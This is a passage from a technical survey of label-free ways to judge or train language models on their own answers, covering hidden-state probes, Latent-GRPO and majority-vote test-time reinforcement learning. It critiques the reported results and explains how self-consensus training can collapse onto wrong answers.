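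The method doesn't require labels showing which answers are right, but it still needs some human guidance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that someone has to construct a dataset with clear positive and negative cases. The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps "true" and "false" throughout, so telling which is which requires other information.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, arguing that such methods find the most prominent feature, which need not be truth. For example, a probe could answer "Yes" to every claim from a left-wing politician and "No" to every claim from a right-wing one. Each pair would get probabilities of 1 and 0, so the formula would give a loss of zero, the same as for a perfect detector of truth.

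Recent experiments with other methods support the objection. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes a test on LIAR, a set of political statements. Although the prompt was about factual correctness, the labels from all but one of the methods matched political leaning better. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, since that rule was not prominent to the model.

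The objection applies at least as strongly to clustering samples. Contrast-consistent search requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation, but clustering has no such constraint. It can group samples by length, format or method if those differences are larger than the difference between right and wrong answers.

Some label-free scores don't use clustering. Furuya and Tanimura measured how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change it most. In reasoning models, the hidden state tended to move more in correct solutions, especially in mathematics. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the score still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length, so it doesn't only measure length.

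Computing this score needs no labels, but the researchers found the pattern by comparing right and wrong solutions. The score also describes one solution at a time and doesn't measure agreement between solutions. Their main comparison pooled questions and left out vote share, so it can't show whether the score would improve on counting answers.

### Truth or recall

A model that has learned a strong association may produce a false answer in much the same way as a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of an association between Barack Obama and Chicago, which leads to the right answer about where he studied but a wrong answer about where he was born. When asked for the birthplace of someone it has learned nothing about, a model may instead guess a plausible city.

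To separate these two kinds of error, they stopped the model from using information about the subject while it answered. They counted an error as one of association if this changed the answer's probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers, using LLaMA-3-8B.

| Method | Guesses | Errors of association |
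|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probe had some information about errors of association, while the answer's probability had none. But most of the probe's success on guesses seems to come from detecting whether the model is recalling something. The way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors guarantees part of the similarity between correct answers and errors of association, since both depend on the subject. But they also found this similarity in tests that didn't use the sorting criterion directly, such as corrupting the hidden state at the last token.

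Their results on geometry are a warning for methods that treat closeness between hidden states as a sign of correctness. In the model's upper layers, the average cosine similarity between hidden states was about 0.2 for correct answers and for errors of association. It was about 0.5 for guesses, so the tightest cluster consisted of errors. They suggest that the hidden states for guesses contain little information about the particular subject and mostly reflect the shared wording of the prompt.

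The result shows that hidden states can be close together because they lack information. Those vectors came from different questions, though, so wrong samples for a single question may not be closer together than right ones.

Errors of association are also more common on popular subjects, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. A detector that performs well on obscure trivia may therefore do worse on the questions people usually ask.

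### What the labels contribute

Correcting the answer key would change neither a model's hidden states nor a count of its answers. Inferring correctness from a pattern in the hidden states requires outside knowledge of how the two are related.

Labelled probes get that knowledge from other questions. CLUE's results suggest that this knowledge can sometimes correct a wrong majority, and the multiple-choice gain shows that it can improve on a baseline that includes agreement. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In the looped-model study, the early probe did no better than a reader of the same text and added nothing measurable once the baseline included agreement.

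Methods that use unlabelled geometry have to assume instead how it relates to correctness, for example that right answers form the largest or most compact group. The evidence for this is much weaker. Representation Consistency improved slightly on voting, but it used labels for tuning. Embedding-Based Agreement did worse than voting on maths when it used the model's own hidden states. Neither result shows that closeness between hidden states can identify the right answer without labels when most samples are wrong.

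Both approaches have difficulty with well-learned misconceptions. A method based on closeness will tend to accept the false answer because the samples agree. A probe that mainly detects recall or self-judgement will tend to accept it too, because the model recalls the answer easily and would probably judge it correct. This may be one reason labelled probes did worse on self-consistent errors.

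## Rewarding answers for lying near the centre of the group

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed using latent agreement to train the model itself, rather than only to choose an answer or flag an error. Their method, Latent-GRPO, uses no labels and assumes that right answers cluster densely in hidden space, with wrong ones scattered around them.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Latent-GRPO is a version of group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each question, the model draws a group of $G$ samples, often eight, and a reward function scores each one. GRPO then subtracts the group's average $\bar r$ from each reward $r_i$ and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation $s$:

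$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \delta}$$

The tiny number $\delta$ prevents division by zero. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token in the sample. Training makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the changes small. A group with identical rewards contributes no signal (*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, 2026).

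Suppose that, under an answer key, three right samples get a reward of 1 and five wrong ones get 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each right sample has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.77.

### How Latent-GRPO finds the centre

Latent-GRPO replaces the answer key with a calculation on the terminal hidden states $h_i$:

1. Scale each vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters:

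$$\tilde h_i = \frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}$$

2. Average the scaled vectors and scale the result to length 1. This is the first centroid, $\mu$.

3. Measure each sample's distance from the centroid, $d_i = \|\tilde h_i - \mu\|$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these distances. Give each sample the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

4. Move the centroid to the weighted average $\sum_i w_i \tilde h_i$, again scaled to length 1. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for five rounds in total.

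5. Measure the distances from the final centroid and calculate the rewards:

$$R_i = \frac{d_{\max} - d_i}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

The nearest sample gets a reward of 1 and the farthest gets 0. The weights reduce how far outliers pull the centroid towards themselves.

Zhang and colleagues argue that scaling the rewards to this range stabilises training. The scaling should make almost no difference in GRPO, because the advantage formula subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread. Doubling every reward or adding 1 to each leaves the advantages the same, apart from the effect of $\delta$.

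### When the right answer is in the minority

For example, eight samples might have vectors that lie in a plane. Five share a wrong answer and point at 0 degrees, while three share the right answer and point at 60 degrees.

The first centroid is at 22 degrees. The wrong samples are 0.38 away from it and the correct ones 0.65, so each correct sample gets less than a thousandth of the weight of a wrong one. This moves the next centroid almost exactly to 0 degrees. The distances are then more spread out, which restores some of the correct samples' weight, and the centroid settles at about 3 degrees.

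| | Five wrong samples | Three right samples |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-GRPO reward | 1 | 0 |
| Latent-GRPO advantage | 0.77 | −1.29 |
| Advantage with an answer key | −0.77 | 1.29 |

Every advantage has the wrong sign, so the update pushes the model in the opposite direction from an update based on an answer key.

A majority vote would have produced the same rewards. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) defines a vote-based reward as 1 if a sample's final answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. When the samples form two tight groups of different sizes, Latent-GRPO reduces to this rule, whatever the angle between the groups. The repeated weighting doesn't change the rewards here because the first centroid was already closer to the larger group.

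### When every sample is right

The two rewards differ when the samples all agree. Suppose eight correct samples point at 0, 1, 2, ..., 7 degrees. A vote or an answer key gives them all the same reward, so the model doesn't change. Latent-GRPO puts the centre at 3.5 degrees and gives rewards of 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The two outermost samples are correct but get an advantage of −1.34, a slightly larger penalty than the minority received in the previous example.

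The rewards would be the same if all the angles were 100 times smaller. Latent-GRPO therefore keeps training on questions that the model already answers reliably, and pushes the model towards its most typical response. Format and wording also affect the last token's hidden state, so the model may partly be learning to end its responses in the usual way.

Zhang and colleagues consider the continuous reward an advantage because it contains more information than a right-or-wrong label. They report that responses given intermediate grades by GPT-4o lay at intermediate distances from the centre. This gives some support to the idea that distance reflects quality, but it does not support using distance to rank eight responses that are all correct.

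### The evidence that right answers cluster

To test their premise, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for one GSM8K question and had GPT-4o grade them. The 913 correct samples averaged a distance of 0.249 from the centroid, and the 34 incorrect ones averaged 1.029, about four times as far. The other 53 presumably got intermediate grades.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The model answered the question correctly in 913 of 1,000 samples, so the centroid of all the vectors was almost certain to lie among the correct ones. If 913 samples had shared a wrong answer, the same calculation would probably have put the centroid among the wrong samples and made the correct ones look like outliers.

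A large distance from the centroid also doesn't mean that the wrong samples are scattered. If all 34 had identical vectors, their average distance could still be 1.029. On the unit sphere, that corresponds to an angle of about 62 degrees, nearly the same as in the two-group example, where both groups are perfectly tight. Showing that the wrong samples are scattered would require measuring the distances between them, and there is already some evidence that failed solutions can cluster.

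The outliers could also be responses that were cut off at the length limit. Such a response usually stops mid-sentence without a final answer, so it would be marked wrong. It would also be far from the centre, because its last hidden state predicts another word, whereas a finished response's last hidden state predicts the end of the text. Counting the unfinished responses among the 34 would be an easy way to check.

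Four more plots show a similar pattern for science and maths questions with the 1.7B and 4B models. Each again covers a single question, and none comes with average distances.

The theoretical argument also has a gap. Zhang and colleagues cite work on neural collapse, in which a classifier's vectors for each class converge on a single point late in training. This happens to every class, so if the analogy holds, samples that share a wrong answer should converge too.

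A further test used groups of eight, as in training. Among three groups chosen as examples, the highest rank correlation between a sample's closeness to the centre and its grade was 0.927. The sample nearest the centre matched the external grader's top choice in about 85% of groups, but that figure is hard to interpret without a chance level. On the question with 913 correct samples, a random pick would be correct 91% of the time.

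### Training results

Zhang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with three different rewards: a verdict from GPT-4o, a rule that compares the final answer with the key, and the latent reward. They trained on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, 3,000 from MATH or 4,500 from Open-Platypus, a mixed collection of maths, science and logic questions. They set aside another 1,000 to 2,000 questions from each dataset for validation. The table shows accuracy after training, in percent.

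| Dataset | Reward | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 53.52 | 64.20 | 72.12 |
| GSM8K | Rule | 58.41 | 71.55 | 79.87 |
| GSM8K | Latent-GRPO | 61.25 | 73.88 | 82.34 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 52.94 | 65.77 | 77.44 |
| MATH | Rule | 55.63 | 42.14 | 62.63 |
| MATH | Latent-GRPO | 58.47 | 78.51 | 77.53 |
| Open-Platypus | GPT-4o | 34.45 | 56.69 | 65.21 |
| Open-Platypus | Latent-GRPO | 40.56 | 64.82 | 78.06 |

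Latent-GRPO had the highest score in all nine comparisons. With Llama 3.2 3B, it also beat the GPT-4o reward by 7 to 11 points on the three datasets.

On GSM8K, Latent-GRPO led the rule-based reward by only 2.3 to 2.8 points. A score from one pass over 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and repeating the training would add more variation. The GPT-4o results suggest that this variation may be large. Models trained with GPT-4o as the judge scored 5 to 8 points lower than those trained with the rule, although GPT-4o should be able to mark primary-school arithmetic almost as well. Either GPT-4o was surprisingly unreliable, or something other than the reward's accuracy changed the results by more than Latent-GRPO's lead.

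#### Which parts of the method mattered

Further GSM8K runs varied either the vector taken from each sample or the way of scoring the group. The table repeats the rule-based results for comparison.

| Version | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-GRPO | 61.25 | 73.88 | 82.34 |
| Average over all tokens | 58.74 | 71.05 | 79.45 |
| Weighted average of key tokens | 57.12 | 69.88 | 78.12 |
| Plain average as the centre | 57.12 | 68.45 | 77.89 |
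| K-means with two groups | 58.85 | 70.12 | 79.23 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 59.43 | 71.56 | 80.56 |
| Rule-based reward | 58.41 | 71.55 | 79.87 |

Averaging over all tokens worked better than focusing on key tokens, such as mathematical operators and words like "therefore", so the useful signal apparently isn't concentrated in them.

The choice of centre mattered more. With a plain average, the latent reward did worse than the rule at every size, and the repeated weighting added 4 to 5 points. Eigenvector centrality, which scores each sample by its similarity to other well-connected samples, did about as well as the rule. In the two-group example, a plain average gives the same rewards as the repeated weighting, so the benefit of the weighting must come from groups with more complicated shapes.

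#### Training time

Training on GSM8K was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast with Latent-GRPO as with GPT-4o, but no faster than with the rule. For the 4B model, one pass through the data took 658 minutes with Latent-GRPO, 651 with the rule and 1,412 with GPT-4o.

The assumed limit of two queries a second explains less than half of the time GPT-4o added. Eight samples for each of 2,000 questions require 16,000 verdicts, which take 133 minutes at that rate, but GPT-4o added 337 minutes for the smallest model and 754 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues also report delays of one to two minutes per call. A judge running on local hardware, or a service with a higher limit, could remove much of the added time.

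Small differences in the timings mean little. With the 0.6B model, Latent-GRPO took 431 minutes and the version with a plain average took 452, even though computing a plain average is just the first step of Latent-GRPO.

### Missing and weak baselines

The method most needs to be compared with a reward based on majority voting. Answers in GSM8K and MATH are easy to extract, and counting them takes almost no compute. Without this baseline, readers cannot tell whether the hidden states contributed anything beyond the vote.

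A vote-based reward can be a strong competitor. In *Label-free steering* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes raised accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 65.5% for voting without training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a vote-based reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds a majority, but the two-group example suggests that Latent-GRPO has a similar weakness.

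The rule-based baseline also looks too weak, especially the 1.7B model's 42.14% on MATH, which is lower than the 0.6B model's score with the same reward. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three models on MATH before and after rule-based GRPO, with their long reasoning mode switched off.

| MATH accuracy | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
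|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, Chen and colleagues | 49.70 | 71.16 | 82.68 |
| Rule-based GRPO, Chen and colleagues | 67.10 | 82.54 | 89.86 |
| Rule-based GRPO, Zhang and colleagues | 55.63 | 42.14 | 62.63 |
| Latent-GRPO, Zhang and colleagues | 58.47 | 78.51 | 77.53 |

The studies aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues trained on 7,496 problems instead of 3,000 and tested on the full set of 5,000. But those differences seem unlikely to explain why a trained 1.7B model scored 29 points below the untrained one. More likely, the training run failed, the rule rejected many right answers because of their format, or the figure is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues say only that rule-based methods "show weakness" on this model.

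Latent-GRPO's score for the 4B model is also lower than the score Chen and colleagues measured without training. Zhang and colleagues' main results include no untrained models, so they don't show how much any of the rewards improved accuracy on these datasets.

Results on GSM8K are similar. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a rule-based reward and groups of eight and got 84.5%, 13 points above the equivalent baseline and 11 above Latent-GRPO. Kim used the whole official training set, so some advantage is to be expected. For Llama 3.2 3B, Kim got 79.0%, almost the same as Latent-GRPO's 78.6%. Latent-GRPO may therefore do about as well as training with an answer key on some models, but outscoring a weak baseline is little evidence that it is better.

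### Results on other tests

Zhang and colleagues checked whether training damaged other abilities by training models on a mixture of datasets and testing them on five benchmarks: two years of AIME, MATH-500, a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a reasoning test (BBH). The table shows the MATH-500 score and the average over all five.

| Model | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, GPT-4o reward | MATH-500, Latent-GRPO | Average, original | Average, GPT-4o reward | Average, Latent-GRPO |
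|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 77.6 | 65.9 | 67.3 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| 1.7B | 93.4 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| 4B | 97.0 | 96.4 | 97.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

After training with Latent-GRPO, the 0.6B model did worse on four of the five tests, losing 10.3 points on MATH-500. Its one gain was about four points on the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems. These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that Latent-GRPO consistently preserves or improves on the original models' performance.

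Some of the loss may not be real. The original models' scores on AIME and MATH-500 are identical to those in Qwen's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which come from the models' long reasoning mode. If Zhang and colleagues copied these scores instead of measuring them again, differences in test settings could explain part of the loss, as well as part of the larger models' gains.

The settings also seem to have changed between experiments. The 4B model scored 97.5% on MATH-500 here but 77.5% on MATH in the main results, even though MATH-500 is a sample of MATH problems. The training data differed too, but a 20-point gap is large for that difference alone.

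The comparison between the two rewards is safer because it doesn't depend on the published scores. Latent-GRPO's average was 0.1 to 1.9 points higher at every model size. Most of the 1.7B model's improvement came from BBH, where its score rose from 54.5% to 68.7%. Training with GPT-4o raised the same score to 67.4%, so the gain doesn't depend on hidden states.

### Limitations and related methods

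The main limitations Zhang and colleagues name are that they have not tested the method on models with 70 billion parameters or more, or on open-ended writing, and that the mathematical theory of why hidden states should cluster is still undeveloped. They describe the method as effective "up to 8B parameters", but the largest model in their results has 4 billion.

They also promised to release their code soon. As of December 2026, neither public code nor an independent replication seems to be available. Reproducing the method from the paper alone would involve some guesswork, because the listed settings include a "temperature parameter" of 0.5 for the centroid algorithm that doesn't appear in its formulas. (An unrelated method, for models that reason in vectors instead of words, is also called Latent-GRPO.)

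Other label-free rewards are based on the course of the reasoning instead of its end point. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning and is meant to work on open-ended tasks, where there may be no common answer to vote for. CoVo splits each response into steps and measures the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer before every step. According to *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, CoVo combines these measurements across all samples that give the same answer and adds a bonus for less predictable steps. An answer's reward therefore depends on both how the model reached it and how many samples gave it. But a model that reasons steadily towards a wrong answer could still earn a high reward, because CoVo doesn't check the answer either.

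## What repeated training on a model's own consensus does

When a model is trained on the vote among its own answers, a mistake in one vote can affect later votes because it changes the model that produces the next answers. If the vote is used only to choose an answer, a mistake affects only that question.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the model draws 64 samples, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, an unchecked answer that training treats as correct. Training uses 32 of these samples. Each gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates the model. The process repeats with fresh samples, for 10 passes through MATH-500 and 80 through the much smaller AIME 2024.

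The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent. AMC is another mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Some improvement is easy to explain, because a vote over many samples can be more accurate than a single sample. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a vote over 64 samples is nearly always right. The pseudo-label is then almost as good as an answer key, and training on it can push the 60% towards 100%.

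Learning to reproduce the starting model's vote would, on its own, only bring single samples up to that vote's accuracy. But after training, single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than its original vote over 64 samples, so what the model learns on one question must help on others. Because each pass takes a new vote, a right answer that starts in the minority can later become the pseudo-label.

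Besides mathematics, the model may also learn to stop and to present its answer properly, since a vote rewards responses that do both. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, probably because it was failing to do one or the other. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) similarly argues that a mismatch in prompt format makes the starting accuracy of Qwen's base models look too low.

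#### Why training tolerates some wrong labels

On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong sample should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were common because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

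But reward accuracy overstates the quality of the training signal. Suppose that out of 100 samples, 17 share a wrong answer that wins the vote, 5 are right, and 78 give other wrong answers. Those 78 correctly receive a reward of 0, so reward accuracy is 78%. GRPO gives each of the 17 winners an advantage of 2.21 and each of the other 83 samples −0.45. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the positive and negative totals are both about 38 in magnitude. Half of the total magnitude therefore goes toward making the winning wrong answer more likely, and the five right samples become less likely.

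### How a wrong majority feeds on itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens to the winning answer's share $p$ if training on one set of votes runs until it can improve no further:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous model. The formula multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update produces only part of this increase, so the table below assumes that each round doubles the odds. A wrong answer starts with 45% of the samples, the right answer with 35%, and other answers with the remaining 20%.

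| Round | Share of the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% |

The wrong answer's share of the votes is also the average reward. During training it rises from 45% to 93%, while accuracy falls from 35% to 5%. Someone watching without an answer key would see the rise but not the fall in accuracy. The vote shares and rewards would have been exactly the same if the answer that started at 45% had been right.

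Chance matters most at the start. With 64 samples, the right answer wins the first vote just under one time in five, and training would then reinforce it. If the first round instead trains the model towards a wrong answer, the right answer's chance of winning the next vote is below one in a thousand. Latent-GRPO can enter the same loop when its centre falls among wrong samples.

He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote, its share of the model's answers converges to 1. They also trained a small Qwen model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of a vote. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

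#### Why weak majorities get strong rewards

GRPO's normalisation makes this loop worse when the vote is weak. Let $f$ be the fraction of samples that match the pseudo-label. As Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *What If Consensus Lies?*, each of them gets an advantage of

$$A^+ = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

| Winning share | Advantage of a winning sample | Advantage of any other sample |
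|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 45% | 1.11 | −0.90 |
| 20% | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 5% | 4.36 | −0.23 |

Winning with 5% of the samples is weak evidence that an answer is correct, but each sample that gives it gets nearly nine times the advantage of a sample in an 80% majority. Because there are fewer such samples, the total push towards the answer is still smaller than at 80%, but it is much larger than it would be without dividing by the standard deviation. When the majority is large, normalisation gives each sample that disagrees a large negative advantage. In round 3 of the earlier example, where 87% of samples give the wrong answer, each correct sample gets an advantage of about −2.6.

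### How often the majority is wrong

Training a model on its own consensus does the most damage on hard questions, where the majority answer is more often wrong. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of questions with a wrong majority on three mathematics tests and found that it rises sharply with difficulty. Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this pattern. Its majority answer was wrong on about 38% of MATH-500 in Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's tests, and on 63% of the harder AIME 2024 at the start of Zuo and colleagues' training.

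Training on a model's own consensus helps less on harder problems. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

### Collapse in longer training

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward. At first the model did as well as or better than one trained with the answer key. Later the vote-based reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewards and the model's accuracy on three competition tests fell. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

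*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every sample agreed, so the model earned the full reward on both questions.

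#### Why more questions can make it worse

He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on problem sets of different sizes. It collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128, even though each problem was repeated far more often in the smaller sets.

The feedback loop on a single question can't explain this, since it would make the model certain of a different answer to each question. Ding (2026) suggests in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that the questions interact through a shared preference, such as a slight tendency to answer 0. In the simplest version, every question has two possible answers and half the questions lean each way, so their effects on the shared preference cancel out. If the preference shifts slightly towards one answer, the questions that lean that way reinforce it more and the others oppose it less, so the shift grows.

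This continues only while the questions are undecided. With votes over three samples, the average push on a question whose favoured answer has probability $p$ is

$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which is largest at about $p = 0.79$. Beyond that point, the model is confident enough for a small shared shift to die out. With more questions in the training set, each one gets a smaller part of the training and takes longer to reach that point, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

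$$N_c = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F_{\max}/F(p)\right]}$$

questions, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial shift and $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared preference affects each answer. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, chosen only for illustration, the limit is about 900 questions if the model starts at 62% confidence and 8,000 if it starts at 73%.

In a small Transformer, removing the shared component prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least at this scale. The theory is less useful for forecasting, because its predictions for individual networks were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

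He et al. propose using collapse to predict how much a model will gain from later training with an answer key, since models that collapse later tend to gain more. They describe this test as label-free, but they define collapse as the step where reward accuracy drops below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires the true answers.

### Gains that don't depend on correct labels

In another experiment, He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers used as pseudo-labels was right, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. A gain on other questions is therefore weak evidence that the majority answers were correct.

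Random rewards can also improve accuracy. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when rewards were based on the true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

*Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

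- GRPO's cap on the size of each update may favour responses that were already likely. Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in a style like computer code would then become stronger, even with random rewards.
- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer, clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
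- Stronger models may simply benefit more from random rewards. Supporters of this view calculate that the cap has too small an effect to matter and report gains on models other than Qwen.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes contamination on the grounds that its training data isn't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the reconstruction result is about the test problems, so clean training data wouldn't rule out contamination.

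Prompts alone may bring out abilities that a model already has. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, even though there was no problem to solve. The pattern was the same in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These results make Zuo and colleagues' largest gains difficult to interpret. Their 36.7-point gain on MATH-500 came from the same Qwen model that gained 21.4 points from random rewards. The 15.1-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence that the model learned something from the votes, because in *Reasoning or Memorization?* both random rewards and rewards for matching a wrong majority did little for Llama or harmed it. The cleanest comparison would be a random-reward run with the same model,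 prompt and settings.

### When training makes agreement less reliable

Consensus training also failed on the redrawn charts from the second section. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce its own majority answers across eight drawings of each chart. They trained on 250 questions about five types of chart and held out 100 questions about pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes.

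In all five runs, the accuracy of the majority answer fell, by 3.6 to 21.2 points on the trained types and by 10.4 to 27.2 points on the held-out types, while agreement on the held-out charts rose. Agreement became worse at separating right from wrong answers on the trained types, where its AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.124, but slightly better on the held-out types, where its AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.100.

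The effect had the same direction in all five runs, but they all used one model and one training configuration. Kaya and colleagues had reported gains on nine benchmarks with a similar method and natural images. They combined the model's outputs token by token, while Khanbayov and Kurban counted final answers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

Training can weaken the link between agreement and correctness even when every label is right. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) studies a method in which one copy of a model, the teacher, reads a verified solution, and another copy, the student, learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the solution.

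They then drew 16 samples per question on four other mathematics tests. After standard training, the accuracy of majority answers fell from 53% to 43% as agreement rose above 60%. With their method, accuracy rose from 60% to 89% over the same range. Among questions with a wrong majority, strong agreement was also least common with their method.

The difference comes from how strongly training pulls the student toward the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 because it is given the solution, while the student gives it 0.01. Standard training weights that preference by 0.9. Jukić and Titov weight it by $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09$ and add a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the student. The student therefore keeps more of its alternatives. A vote-share threshold set before training to flag errors may be useless afterwards.

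### Handling the same votes more cautiously

Several fixes still use only the model's own samples as evidence. The simplest ignores doubtful votes. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drew 64 samples for each MATH-500 problem and found that frequent answers were usually right and rare ones usually wrong. Answers of middling frequency could be right or wrong, and they caused many of the false rewards.

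#### Abstaining and penalising unlikely answers

Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, the wrong answer has 45% but leads by only 10 points, so the method gives it no positive label and the loop doesn't start. But the method would accept a wrong answer with 62% of the samples.

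The method also penalises answers that are both rare and uncertain, meaning that less than 12.5% of the samples give the answer and the model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as average while it wrote those samples. A rare answer that the model reached confidently is not penalised, but a correct answer still is if it is both rare and uncertain.

With 32 samples per vote, the new method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five tests to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary test-time reinforcement learning. Most of the difference came from Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, where the new method reached 41.6% and the ordinary method peaked at 14.5% before declining. On the other four tests, the new method led by an average of 2.8 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, it led by an average of 1.6 points over all five tests but did worse than the ordinary method on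 Minerva.

#### Smaller updates for unreliable votes

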